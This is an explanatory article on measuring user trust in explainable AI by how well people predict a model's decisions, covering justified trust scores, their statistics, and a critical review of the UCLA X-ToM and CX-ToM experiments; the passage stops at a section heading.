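# Measuring user trust in explainable AI by how well users predict a model's decisions

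## Why would anyone measure trust by asking people to predict a model?

Explainable AI (XAI) research develops methods for giving people reasons for, or insight into, a model's outputs. One of its aims is to help people trust models as much as the models deserve, and researchers who pursue that aim need a way to measure trust. They usually ask people how much they trust the model, but some studies instead test whether people can predict what the model will do.

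In one trial of such a test, a person might study a series of animal photographs, each with an image classifier's label and an explanation of why it chose that label. *CX-ToM* (Akula, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), gives an example: the classifier called an animal a goat and not a sheep because it had a beard and horns and no wool. The person then sees a new photograph, say of a horned sheep just after shearing, and has to predict the classifier's label without seeing it. The researchers mark the response against the classifier's label, not the actual animal, so if the classifier labels the sheep a goat, a person who answered "goat" is correct because they predicted the mistake.

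In a prediction test, a person sees an input but not the model's answer, and says either what the model will output or whether it will be right.

These studies use several types of explanation. A saliency map is an image overlay that marks the regions that most influenced a model's output. Feature weights give each part of the input a number for its share in the output. LIME finds these numbers by fitting a simple model that imitates the complex one around a single input, and SHAP finds them with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors. Concept explanations are based on ideas a person would use, such as stripes or wool. A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as adding wool to the goat and removing its beard and horns. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues,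 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies of explanations and found that feature-based methods, which include saliency maps, LIME and SHAP, were the most common.

### Trust and reliance

Much of the vocabulary of trust in machines comes from research on older automation, such as autopilots and industrial controllers. In *Trust in Automation*, a review of that research, Lee and See (2004) defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual faces uncertainty and is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or another person. Under this definition, trust applies only when the person depends on the agent for something.

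Reliance is acting on a model's advice, regardless of how one feels about the model. To distinguish reliance from trust, Lee and See used a theory from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust influences reliance but does not determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill. A researcher who watches people follow a machine's advice therefore has not yet observed their trust.

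People can rely on a machine too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite error and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Appropriate reliance means following the model's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

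Trust can also be too high or too low. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the system's capability, distrust when it falls short, and calibrated trust when the two match. They also define resolution, which is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. Someone who trusts a classifier about equally on sharp photographs and on dark ones, though it fails on most of the dark ones, has poor resolution. More trust is not always better. An explanation that lowers a user's trust in a bad model has succeeded, but a measure that records only the amount of trust would count it as a failure.

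### Three ways to measure it

Researchers most often measure trust with questionnaires. Of the 97 papers in the survey by Rong and colleagues, 31 measured trust, and 18 of those used questionnaires, according to the survey's discussion. In five of the 18, participants rated a single statement saying, in effect, that they trusted the system's recommendations or decisions. Others used an established questionnaire, most often *Trust in Automation*.

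*Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a guide to evaluation by the psychologist Robert Hoffman and colleagues, includes a trust scale written for XAI. Users rate their agreement with eight statements on a five-point scale. The statements cover confidence in the tool, the predictability of its outputs, its reliability, the user's sense of safety in relying on it, its speed, the user's wariness, whether it would outperform a novice, and whether the user likes making decisions with it. A person could agree that a tool works quickly without trusting it at all. In *Explainability in Focus* (2025), a report on an expert seminar about evaluating explanations, Stumpf, Teso and Daly remark that the Hoffman questionnaire tends to include concepts other than trust.

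The second most common approach is to count how often users' decisions agree with the model's. Rong and colleagues found that four of the 31 papers did this, one of which also used a questionnaire. They call this measure "observed trust", although in Lee and See's terms it measures reliance. Agreement is more informative when researchers separate the model's correct decisions from its wrong ones, because frequent agreement with wrong decisions suggests overtrust and infrequent agreement with correct ones suggests undertrust.

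But users may also agree with a model because its explanation is persuasive, whether or not the answer is correct, or because they reached the same conclusion on their own. To address the second possibility, Stumpf and colleagues describe a design in which users commit to an answer before seeing the system's recommendation. Researchers then count how often those who disagreed with the system switch to its answer. Even this measures behaviour, and Stumpf and colleagues write that reliance can indicate trust but does not entail it.

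The remaining family is prediction tests, whose classification is disputed. Rong and colleagues class them as measures of "objective understanding" rather than trust, together with tasks such as picking out the features that a model uses. This category includes both tests in which users name the model's output and tests in which they say when the model will be wrong. A researcher who reports a prediction score as trust is therefore interpreting it in a way that the survey's categories do not support.

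### What was wrong with asking

Complaints about self-reported trust, which people rate on a questionnaire, show most clearly why a prediction test is attractive. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) contains several of these complaints. It is the earlier version of the 2023 guide, and the group wrote it in connection with an XAI programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense.

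People sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems. A user may sincerely report that an explanation made the model clear when their understanding is incomplete or wrong, and a rating scale won't reveal this. A prediction test can reveal it by comparing the user's predictions with the model's actual output.

The lack of a correct answer to check ratings against is a particular problem for trust. Two users might both give a classifier four out of five for trustworthiness, though only one has noticed that it fails on dark photographs and is rating it on the others. Whether their trust is appropriate depends on how it compares with what the system can do, and an overall rating measures only the trust. With predictions, a researcher can see in which cases each user expected the model to succeed or fail.

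Hoffman and colleagues also objected that existing scales treated trust as a fixed state, measured once at the end of the experiment. Trust changes with experience, and they wanted to track those changes. This objection is more about when to measure than what to measure. Their remedy was to give the questionnaire, or selected items from it, repeatedly during the experiment.

Rong and colleagues add that a single statement cannot capture the different aspects of trust, and that people may say they trust a model and then not follow it. They advise collecting both self-reports and observed behaviour. Nobody in this discussion proposed giving up questionnaires. The case for prediction is that it catches errors that people cannot report because they do not know they are making them.

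### From simulating a model to justified trust

XAI researchers first used the prediction test to grade explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, objected that researchers were judging models interpretable largely because they looked interpretable to them. They proposed three levels of evaluation. In the most demanding, real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. The cheapest involves no people and uses a proxy for interpretability, such as how few features a model uses. The middle level consists of experiments in which people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Lay people can take part, which makes these experiments cheaper and allows larger samples.

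They gave three examples of simplified tasks. In a binary forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, "regardless of the true output". In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and must say what change to the input would make the model give a different, specified answer. In the goat example, a person would do well at forward simulation by predicting the classifier's label, and at counterfactual simulation by naming wool as the thing to change.

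Forced choice records a preference, whereas the two simulation tasks have right and wrong answers. The reasoning behind these tasks is that someone who can predict what a model will do must have learned something about how it works. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs, and say this indicates that the person understands why the model produces its outputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim discuss trust separately, as one of several qualities, including fairness and privacy, that interpretability might help people check. They do not propose simulation as a way to measure trust.

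Hoffman and colleagues brought the two subjects into a single scheme in 2018. It rests on the hypothesis that good explanations satisfy users and help them form a good mental model, which is a person's internal picture of how a system works and when it fails. A good mental model would then lead users to trust the system appropriately and perform well with it. Each part of this chain needs its own measures, and the guide has separate sections for explanation quality and satisfaction, for mental models, for curiosity, for trust and for performance.

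Hoffman and colleagues put the prediction task in their section on mental models, as one of eleven methods for finding out what a person thinks is going on inside a system. Other methods include thinking aloud and drawing diagrams. They valued the task as a quick way to get a look at the mental model. They advised researchers to ask for a confidence rating and a written justification with each prediction, and to have a clear rationale for their choice of test cases. The section on performance also covers predictions, which researchers can score for speed and correctness and compare between typical and unusual cases. The 2023 revision keeps predictions in both sections.

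Hoffman and colleagues devote a section to trust and offer a questionnaire to measure it. They also distinguish justified from unjustified trust, and the UCLA score later took its name from this distinction. People always have some mixture, they wrote, of justified and unjustified trust and of justified and unjustified mistrust. If the goat classifier handles clear photographs well but dark ones badly, a user's trust in it is justified for the clear photographs and unjustified for the dark ones. The same test applies to mistrust. The mixture also changes over time. In one of their illustrations, a cautious user reads a good explanation and comes to trust an image classifier with good reason. The classifier then makes a mistake that no human would make, and the user starts to doubt all its answers, including the correct ones. More explanation and more experience may bring the user back to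 appropriate trust.

Hoffman and colleagues do link prediction to trust. In a table of the questions that lead people to seek explanations, they pair "What will it do next?" with a feeling of trust based on the system being observable and predictable, and users report on the trust scale whether they find the outputs predictable. Neither of these makes successful prediction a measure of trust. Hoffman and colleagues were cautious even about the smaller inference from successful prediction to a good mental model. In 2018 they called it a hypothesis, "not to be taken for granted", that a measure of performance also measures the quality of a mental model, and *Measures for explainable AI* extends the caution to users' ability to predict the AI.

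*X-ToM* (Akula, Liu and colleagues, 2019) scored trust with a task that Hoffman and colleagues had used to examine mental models. In the second phase of the experiment, participants who had received explanations saw new images and answered multiple-choice questions about what the system would output. The UCLA group used these answers to compute justified trust, an idea it credited to earlier work, broadly as the share of the system's successes and the share of its failures that a person expected. The group presented the result as "a new objective measure of trust" because, according to previous studies, trust correlates closely with how well people understand a system and how accurately they can predict its performance.

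## How is the score calculated, and what does a given value mean?

To calculate justified trust, a researcher needs to know whether the model classified each test image correctly and whether the person expected it to. Akula and colleagues define justified positive trust (JPT) as the share of correctly classified images that the person expected the model to get right. Justified negative trust (JNT) is the share of misclassified images that the person expected it to get wrong.

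JPT = (images in C on which the person expected success) ÷ (all images in C)

JNT = (images in W on which the person expected failure) ÷ (all images in W)

*CX-ToM* (Akula et al.) defines the justified trust score as JPT plus JNT. Each part ranges from 0 to 100%, so the score ranges from 0 to 200%.

*X-ToM* defines a third quantity, "Reliance" (Rc), as the share of all the model's results, both successes and failures, that the person predicts correctly. The name is misleading because nobody in the test has to act on the model's advice.

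### The original formulas

The UCLA group first wrote these definitions for a system that finds body parts in photographs of people. One mark per photograph would be too coarse for such a system, which may find the torso and miss the left arm. Akula and colleagues therefore compare two graphs. A graph in this sense is a diagram with a node for each object or body part and a line, called an edge, for each spatial relationship between them. One graph, M, contains what the system detects in an image. The other, U, contains what the user expects it to detect. (The symbols in the paper are pg^M and pg^MinU, where pg stands for "parse graph" and MinU for the machine's mind as the user pictures it.)

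Researchers have to estimate U from the user's answers to multiple-choice questions. In one sample question, the user sees four photographs and must say in which of them the machine can correctly detect the person's left arm. In other questions, the user must say which part of the image contributes most to a detection, because the system can find a body part in three ways. Its α process detects the part directly from the image. Its β process infers the part from smaller ones, such as an upper body from two arms and a torso. Its γ process infers the part from a larger one, such as a right leg from the outline of the lower body.

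For turn i of the game and process z, the formulas are:

ΔJPT(i, z) = ‖U⁺(i, z) ∩ M⁺(i)‖ ÷ ‖M⁺(i)‖

ΔJNT(i, z) = ‖U⁻(i, z) ∩ M⁻(i)‖ ÷ ‖M⁻(i)‖

ΔRc(i, z) = ‖U(i, z) ∩ M(i, z)‖ ÷ ‖M(i)‖

A plus sign marks the parts that the system detects accurately, or that the user expects it to detect accurately. A minus sign marks actual or expected failures. ∩ means the nodes and edges that two graphs share, and the double bars give the size of a graph. ΔJPT is therefore the share of the system's successful detections that the user expected, and ΔJNT is the same share for its failures. ΔRc measures the overlap of the whole graphs. To get JPT, JNT and Rc, the researchers add up the Δ values over all turns and the three processes, then divide by N, the number of games.

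Suppose the system looks for ten parts in a photograph, finds eight, and misses the left arm and the left hand. A user expects it to miss the left arm and the right foot. Counting only nodes, not the three processes, the user expected seven of the eight successes, so JPT is 87.5%. The user also expected one of the two failures, so JNT is 50%. The user was right about eight of the ten parts, so Rc is 80%.

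The full formulas are harder to read as percentages. The denominator of ΔJPT does not separate the three processes, so if a user expects the system to find the left arm by both α and β, the arm can count twice and JPT can exceed 100%. N counts games while i counts turns, so the result is an average only if each game contributes one turn. A user who leaves a photograph unticked in the sample question may expect a failure or may have no idea, and the formulas don't account for the second case. These problems don't affect the plain version for classifiers, as long as the person has to answer for every image.

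### Two users, one model

Suppose a classifier is right on 80 of 100 images. User A always expects it to be right. User B expects it to be right on 64 of those 80 images and wrong on 12 of the other 20. The table also includes a more suspicious user, C, and two people who know nothing about the model.

| User | JPT | JNT | Sum | Overall accuracy (Rc) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, always expects success | 100% | 0% | 100% | 80% |
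| B | 80% | 60% | 140% | 76% |
| C | 60% | 80% | 140% | 64% |
| Flips a coin (on average) | 50% | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Always expects failure | 0% | 100% | 100% | 20% |

User A has higher overall accuracy than user B (80% to 76%), but B has the higher sum (140% to 100%). A's accuracy comes entirely from the model's good record, since A would give the same answers about any model. B has some idea of which images the model will get wrong, but has lower overall accuracy because B also doubts the model on 16 images that it gets right.

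The two measures disagree because they weight successes and failures differently. Let p be the share of images that the model gets right. The person's correct expectations then consist of a share JPT of the model's successes and a share JNT of its failures, so

Rc = p × JPT + (1 − p) × JNT.

For user B this gives 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%. Akula and colleagues write that Rc is proportional to the sum of JPT and JNT, but that is true only when the model is right half the time. Both weights are then one half, and Rc is half the sum. If the model is right 80% of the time, adding ten points to JPT raises Rc by eight points, while adding ten points to JNT raises it by only two, even though either change raises the sum by ten.

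Rc can therefore rank the same two people differently depending on which model they are judging. If users A and B kept the same JPT and JNT, they would tie on Rc with a model that is right 75% of the time, and B would score higher with any less accurate model, although their sums would not change.

The sum has its own weakness because JNT often depends on very few images. In the example, one image from W counts for five percentage points of the sum, while one image from C counts for only 1.25. If the model gets every test image right, W is empty and JNT is undefined. The sum also hides the difference between users B and C, who both score 140%. User C anticipates more of the model's failures but doubts it on 40% of the images it gets right. A researcher who wants to know whether people trust a model too much or too little has to look at JPT and JNT separately.

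### What a guesser scores

Suppose a person knows nothing about the model and expects success on a random share q of the images. On average, they expect success on a share q of C, so their JPT is q, and failure on a share 1 − q of W, so their JNT is 1 − q. The two add up to 100%, whatever q is and however accurate the model is. This is why user A, the coin-flipper and the person who always expects failure all have a sum of 100%.

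A sum of 100% means that the person cannot tell the model's successes from its failures, so the useful part of the scale starts at 100%. A sum well below 100% means that the person tends to expect success more often when the model fails than when it succeeds. Rc has no fixed value that indicates guessing. With the 80% model, a guesser's Rc can be anywhere between 20% and 80%, depending on q.

Luck also affects the score, especially in a short test. A coin-flipper's sum over the 100 images has a standard deviation of 12.5 points, so a sum of 110% would be unremarkable. Akula and colleagues tested each participant in the main *CX-ToM* experiment on eight images. If a model got two of the eight wrong, a participant's JNT could only be 0, 50 or 100%, and a coin-flipper's sum would have a standard deviation of about 41 points. One person's sum on such a test would mean very little, but an average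 over many people could still be informative.

Psychologists have long dealt with the same problem in signal detection, the study of how well people tell a signal from noise. A listener who says "yes" on every trial catches every faint tone, so researchers also count how often the listener says "yes" when there was no tone. In a prediction test, the signal is the model being right. JPT is the hit rate, the share of signals that the person reports. JNT is the correct rejection rate, the share of non-signals that the person rejects. The sum of the two, minus 100%, is Youden's J, a statistic that medical researchers use to rate diagnostic tests. User A has a J of 0%, and user B has a J of 40%.

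Response bias, the tendency to give one answer more readily than the other, doesn't change the expected sum of someone who is only guessing, but it can change the sum of someone who knows something. In the standard account, each image gives the person an impression of how well the model will do, and the person expects success whenever that impression passes a cutoff. Suppose the impressions follow two normal curves of equal width, one for images the model gets right and one for images it gets wrong. User B's figures then imply that the curves are about 1.1 standard deviations apart. If B lowered the cutoff until JNT fell to 20%, JPT would rise to about 97%. B's sum would fall from 140% to 117%, even though B knew just as much about the model, and B's overall accuracy would rise from 76% to about 82%. A change in the sum or in overall accuracy can therefore reflect a change in general optimism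 about the model, and researchers can check for this by seeing whether JPT and JNT have moved in opposite directions.

### Will it be right, or what will it output?

Calculating JPT and JNT requires knowing whether a person expects the model to be right, but in many prediction tests people predict the model's output instead. The two predictions are equivalent when there are only two possible outputs and the person knows the true answer. For example, if a classifier can only choose between goat and sheep, and the person can see that the animal is a sheep, then predicting "sheep" means expecting the model to be right and predicting "goat" means expecting it to be wrong.

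Naming the output is harder when there are more than two. Suppose a classifier with many animal labels labels the sheep a goat. A person who predicted "antelope" was right to expect a failure, which counts towards JNT, but named the wrong output. Similarly, someone may know that a model fails on dark photographs without knowing which labels it will give them.

Even with two possible outputs, predicting what the model will output is also different from predicting whether it will be correct when the person does not know the true answer. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal used two tasks. In the first, a model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, which a reader can usually see for themselves. In the second, a model used records about individuals to predict whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. A participant might correctly predict that the model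 will output "more than $50,000" without knowing whether that is true.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict whether a simulated AI would put an artificial time series, drawn as a line on a chart, into class A or class B. They designed the task so that participants had no outside knowledge to draw on. Each person practised on 20 charts with feedback, then made 20 predictions without it. Their score was the share of those 20 predictions that matched the AI's classification. A perfect score would show that someone had found a rule that reproduces the AI's decisions, but not whether they thought those decisions were correct, so a researcher could not calculate JPT or JNT from it.

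In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) had people make both kinds of prediction about a model that answered questions about images. One set of participants predicted whether the model would answer correctly. Always saying "correct" would have scored 58.29%, and people with no experience of the model scored 62.66%. Other participants tried to pick the model's exact answer from 1,000 possibilities. Always choosing its most frequent answer, "no", would have scored 13.4%, and choosing its most frequent answer to each question would have scored 31.43%. People with no experience scored 21.27%. The 63% on the first test and the 21% on the second can't be compared without knowing what guessing would score on each, and on the second test that depends on how much the guesser already knows about the model's usual answers.

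For the exact-answer test, Chandrasekaran and colleagues paired questions with random images, and they cite an estimate that about 79% of such pairs make no sense together. A participant might have to predict what colour the model would say an umbrella is in a picture with no umbrella. The model still gives an answer, which a person can learn to predict, but no colour is correct, so the pair belongs in neither C nor W.

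People who know the true answer can often predict a model's outputs while ignoring the model. Someone who always names the animal in the photograph will match an 80% accurate classifier on 80% of images. Hase and Bansal prevented this by testing people on equal numbers of cases that the model got right and wrong, so that strategy scores only 50%. This balancing also makes p one half, so Rc and the sum of JPT and JNT rank people in the same order. But an accurate model fails more often in a balanced test than in use, so a person who has rightly learned to expect success most of the time will look too trusting.

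Researchers must also keep the explanation from giving away the output. LIME, for example, displays the model's predicted probability along with its feature weights, so a person who saw its explanation of a test case could read off the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore explained one set of cases and tested people on another. *ConSim* (2025), a method for testing concept explanations, likewise has a final phase that uses new samples and doesn't show the model's predictions. Its score is the share of the model's outputs guessed correctly.

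The UCLA papers mix up whether the model will be correct with what it will output. In the preprint of *CX-ToM*, Akula and colleagues define JPT and JNT by whether the person felt the model would be correct, but then restate justified trust as whether users can reliably predict the model's output. The test asked people to predict the classifier's label.

The published scores make more sense as the share of the model's labels that people predicted correctly than as the sum of JPT and JNT. If they were the sum, random guessing would earn 100%, but Akula and colleagues list it at 6.6%. Their highest score for any group is 74.5%, so every group would have done worse than chance. Guessing at random among all 80 classes in the experiment would earn 1.25%, and 6.6% would fit a choice among about 15 options. A justified trust score of 50% in *CX-ToM* is therefore best read as something like "predicted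 half of the model's labels". The score does not separate the labels the model got right from those it got wrong.

### Partial credit when there are many possible outputs

Right-or-wrong marking becomes less useful as the number of possible outputs grows. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025) had 86 people watch a program play a version of tic-tac-toe with 36 squares, where four in a row wins. Each participant then predicted the program's next move four times. Ten people named the right square on the first prediction, 3 on the second, 3 on the third and 80 on the fourth. Because nearly everyone got the same mark on each of the last three predictions, the marks could hardly separate people who had seen different explanations.

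Many of the wrong answers were close. On the second prediction, 61.6% of participants chose a square that the program ranked fourth best, and right-or-wrong marking gave them the same zero as someone who chose its worst square. Koujalgi and colleagues proposed to give partial credit using the program's own estimates of its options. Their Loss in Value measure is

LV(a, aᵢ) = V(a) − V(aᵢ),

where a is the action that the program took, aᵢ is the action that participant i predicted, and V is the value that the program assigns to an action. In this game, V was the program's estimated chance of winning minus its estimated chance of losing. A correct prediction has a loss of zero. So does a wrong prediction if the program rated the two moves equally and had to pick one arbitrarily.

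They also proposed Loss in Rank, which counts how many places down the program's list the predicted move stood. It can differ a good deal from Loss in Value. On the first prediction, the program valued its best square at 0.2118 and its second best at 0.2009. On the second, the values were 0.2438 and 0.2011. Predicting the second-best square gives a Loss in Rank of one both times, but the Loss in Value is 0.0109 in the first case and 0.0427 in the second, about four times as much. Loss in Value penalizes the first mistake less because the program gave the two moves similar values.

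In this study, the new measures added little to right-or-wrong marking, which had shown no significant differences between the eight groups. Loss in Rank showed one significant difference, on the first prediction, where people who saw a particular pair of explanations chose squares that ranked on average 15.4 places below the program's choice, compared with 5.1 to 10.6 places for the other groups. A reanalysis of an earlier experiment, which had only four possible actions, found no significant differences by either measure. No scoring method can distinguish between participants who give the same answer, as most did on the last prediction.

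In *Loss in Value*, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025) applied the measure of that name to each prediction separately, which made it more revealing. They gave 69 people one of two versions of the explanations for a similar game-playing program and asked for 17 predictions over three games. Judged by eye from plots, the two groups differed on six of the 17 predictions when scored by Loss in Value, but on only one when marked right or wrong.

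The participants' comments suggested that the cause was a list, shown in one version, of the five moves that the program had rated highest on its previous turn. Over a third of the people who saw that version commented on how useful the list was. For three of the six predictions, the game was continuing much as before, so a move from the old list was usually a good guess. For the other three, the latest move had changed the game and the list was out of date. People who had seen the list chose from it anyway, and did worse than people who had not seen it. An average over all 17 predictions could have hidden this, because the same explanation helped people in some positions and misled them in others.

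The measure also works for classifiers that give a probability for each class. If a classifier gives an animal a 48% chance of being a sheep and a 46% chance of being a goat, a person who predicts "goat" loses two points. If the chances are 97% for sheep and 1% for goat, the person loses 96 points for the same prediction.

The Loss in Value expected from random guessing varies between decisions. In one decision from the four-action game, the program valued its options at 31, −28, −284 and −313, so a random guess would lose 179.5 points on average. If the four values had been nearly equal, a random guess would have lost almost nothing. Averaging losses across decisions therefore gives the most weight to those where the program's values differed most. The measure also reflects only how well a person predicts the model's output, so someone can score zero loss by correctly predicting a move they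 believe is a blunder.

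## What did the studies that introduced the score find?

Between 2019 and 2022, the UCLA group published several experiments in which people studied a model with one type of explanation, or with none, and then took a prediction test. People who saw the group's own explanations scored much higher than the rest, and saliency maps usually helped little. The main results come from a single session, though small follow-ups repeated the test over several sessions.

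### A dialogue about a blurred photograph

In *X-ToM*, Akula and colleagues turned explanation into a game in which the player sees a blurred photograph and has a task, such as deciding whether the person in it is walking or running. The system has already searched the sharp version for body parts. The player picks questions from a list, such as where the left arm is, and the system answers by unblurring a round patch, called a bubble. For each answer, the system chooses the patch's size and sharpness, the body part to reveal, and which of its three detection processes to illustrate.

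"ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others perceive and believe. The system estimates what the player has understood so far and uses that estimate to choose the next bubble. It learned to choose through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, in games with about 2,400 online workers. The reward was higher when workers solved the task with few bubbles and reported being confident and satisfied.

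The estimate of the player's understanding made the games shorter. In 500 further games, players solved 81.3% of the tasks and saw an average of 10.5 bubbles. Without the estimate, they solved 77.1% and saw 28. These games tested how well people could recognise a blurred image, not how well they could predict the system.

For the prediction test, the researchers recruited 120 people from the university's psychology subject pool and assigned them at random to three groups. One group used the dialogue, another saw only the system's answers, and the third saw the answers with saliency maps. Everyone then answered the multiple-choice questions about new, sharp photographs.

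The dialogue group had higher JPT, JNT and Rc scores than either of the other groups. The differences were significant at p < 0.01, meaning that differences this large would arise less than 1% of the time if the type of explanation had no effect. Greater optimism about the system would not alone explain higher scores on both JPT and JNT. The saliency-map group did no better than the group that saw only answers. The dialogue group also rated its explanations as more useful and detailed, but no more understandable, and it answered the test questions no faster.

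Akula and colleagues suggest that saliency maps failed because they show which parts of the image the system used but not how it reached its answer. However, the test favored the dialogue. For one question, participants had to identify which small part of the image contributes most to inferring the larger part around it. The dialogue had illustrated this process, which a saliency map cannot show. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people learned what the dialogue taught, but weaker evidence that saliency maps leave people unable to predict a system's mistakes.

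The size of the effect is hard to judge because the group scores appear only in a bar chart. The caption calls the scores gains, but the researchers don't describe a test before the explanations that could serve as a baseline. They also don't give the number of test images or the size of each group. *CX-ToM* and *Explainable AI as Collaborative Task Solving*, a short workshop paper by Akula, Liu and colleagues, report the same 120-person experiment, so the three accounts are one piece of evidence.

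### Fault-lines

The dialogue worked only with a system that represents a body as a graph of parts. *CoCoX* (Akula, Wang and Zhu, 2020) proposed a type of counterfactual explanation for ordinary image classifiers, called a fault-line. A fault-line, such as the goat explanation, is the smallest set of concepts that someone would have to add to or remove from an image to change the classifier's label to another specified label.

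To build fault-lines, the method first finds the image patches that most influence the classifier and groups similar patches into concepts, such as stripes or wool. It then estimates how much each concept matters to each label. Finally, it looks for the smallest set of concepts it can add to or remove from the classifier's internal representation of the image to change the label. The researchers deleted noisy concepts and fault-lines by hand because they could not find a way to automate this. They don't mention any similar clean-up of the explanations they compared with fault-lines.

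In *CX-ToM*, Akula and colleagues combined fault-lines with an estimate of what the user understands. A classifier with many labels allows thousands of comparisons, some more informative than others. If it labels a picture "woman", a user who already knows it can tell people from animals will learn more from a comparison with "man" than from one with "deer". The system learned to choose comparisons in sessions with 15 people, and its reward depended on whether they could then answer a question about the features the classifier had used.

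The main experiment used VGG-16, a widely used image classifier, and 80 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers randomly assigned non-experts to eleven groups of 12, and experts, who had experience training image classifiers, to eleven groups of 5. Everyone first studied 25 images with the classifier's labels, and every group except the no-explanation group also saw one type of explanation. Each person then predicted the classifier's labels for eight new images, without explanations. The researchers later tested SHAP on 12 more non-experts.

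The table gives the average justified trust scores, with the figures that the researchers print as standard deviations.

| Explanation | Type | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 21.4% ± 2.7 | 28.1% ± 4.1 |
| CAM | Saliency map | 24.0% ± 1.9 | 37.1% ± 3.9 |
| Grad-CAM | Saliency map | 29.2% ± 3.1 | 39.1% ± 2.1 |
| LRP | Saliency map | 31.1% ± 2.5 | 51.1% ± 3.1 |
| SmoothGrad | Saliency map | 37.6% ± 2.9 | 40.7% ± 2.1 |
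| SHAP | Feature weights | 40.9% ± 2.0 | not tested |
| LIME | Feature weights | 46.1% ± 1.2 | 42.1% ± 3.1 |
| TCAV | Concepts | 49.7% ± 3.3 | 55.1% ± 3.3 |
| CVE | Counterfactual | 50.9% ± 3.0 | 64.5% ± 3.7 |
| CEM | Counterfactual | 51.0% ± 2.1 | 61.1% ± 2.2 |
| Fault-lines alone | Counterfactual, with concepts | 69.1% ± 2.1 | 70.5% ± 1.3 |
| CX-ToM | Fault-lines chosen for the user | 72.1% ± 1.1 | 74.5% ± 0.7 |

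If the scores are the share of the classifier's labels that people predicted correctly, non-experts who used CX-ToM got more than three times as many right as those who saw no explanations. Concept and counterfactual explanations had the next-highest scores, and CAM and Grad-CAM were near the bottom in both participant pools.

The scores without explanations are surprisingly low. People could predict the classifier's output whenever it was right just by correctly naming the object in the photograph, so a score of 21.4% suggests that the classifier was often wrong on the test images or that people often did not know the right name. Akula and colleagues don't report the classifier's accuracy on those images or how many labels people had to choose from.

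If users had trouble because they did not know the breed names, fault-lines may have helped them learn the names. According to one fault-line, the classifier would change its label from deerhound to greyhound if the dog lost its woolliness and gained a black and white pattern. A user who could not tell the two breeds apart would learn a way to do so, and would then predict more of the classifier's correct labels without getting better at predicting when it fails. Users would learn less about telling breeds apart from a saliency map, which only highlights part of the dog. Separate JPT and JNT scores would have helped test this.

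The same researchers designed the explanation that performed best, the training procedure and the test. An explanation that contrasts two labels is well suited to a test in which users predict a label. This doesn't invalidate the result, but none of the papers in this series reports a replication by another group.

### Do the figures add up?

Most of the published averages, like the 6.6% listed for random guessing, do not fit the design that the researchers describe. If each image earns one right-or-wrong mark, five experts and eight images produce 40 marks, so the group's average must be a multiple of 2.5%, but none of the eleven expert averages is. Twelve non-experts produce 96 marks, and only three of the twelve non-expert averages (24.0%, 29.2% and 51.0%) correspond to a whole number of correct answers.

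The standard deviations are also too small. One person's score on eight images can change only in steps of 12.5 points. For 12 people to average about 72% with the least possible spread, nine must get six images right and three must get five. The standard deviation would then be between 5 and 6 points, but the figure printed for CX-ToM is 1.1. Even if the printed figures are really standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of a group's average and are smaller, the standard error for those 12 scores would be about 1.6. Partial credit or several questions about each image could explain both the averages and the spreads, but the researchers don't describe using either method.

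The text is also inconsistent with the table on SmoothGrad. Akula and colleagues write that scores with CAM, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad did not differ significantly from those with no explanation. Yet the table shows that non-experts averaged 37.6% with SmoothGrad and 21.4% without explanations, with both standard deviations below 3 points. With spreads that small, a 16-point gap would be clearly significant, even if the printed figures were standard errors. But when each person's score is based on eight right-or-wrong answers, the standard deviation would normally be about 15 points. The gap's significance would then be doubtful after correcting for ten comparisons with the no-explanation group, so the text may be right and the printed standard deviations wrong.

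The paper is also unclear about how many people took part. Its main description of the experiment says the researchers recruited 150 non-experts, but its methods section says 120, the number in the earlier dialogue experiment. Neither figure matches the 132 people needed for eleven groups of 12.

The CoCoX chapter of Akula's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Gaining Justified Human Trust by Improving Explainability in Vision and Language Reasoning*, contains a larger discrepancy. The chapter describes a smaller experiment, with 40 classes, 15 images to study and 5 test images. Each group had 6 non-experts or 2 experts. Yet its 20 average scores and their standard deviations are identical to those in *CX-ToM* for the same explanations. Two separate experiments would almost never produce identical figures, so the two tables probably contain the same data. Neither the thesis nor the later paper explains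 the difference in design. *CoCoX* and *CX-ToM* should therefore not count as independent confirmations of each other.

If the averages are correct, the largest differences are unlikely to be due to chance. With 12 people each giving eight right-or-wrong answers, a group's average would have a standard error of roughly 4 or 5 percentage points, and the gap between CX-ToM and no explanation is 51 points. Even with the thesis's smaller groups, chance would rarely produce the 48-point gap between fault-lines and no explanation. The benefit of choosing fault-lines for each user is much less certain, because it was only 3 points among non-experts, or about three answers out of 96.

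### Other classifiers, and birds

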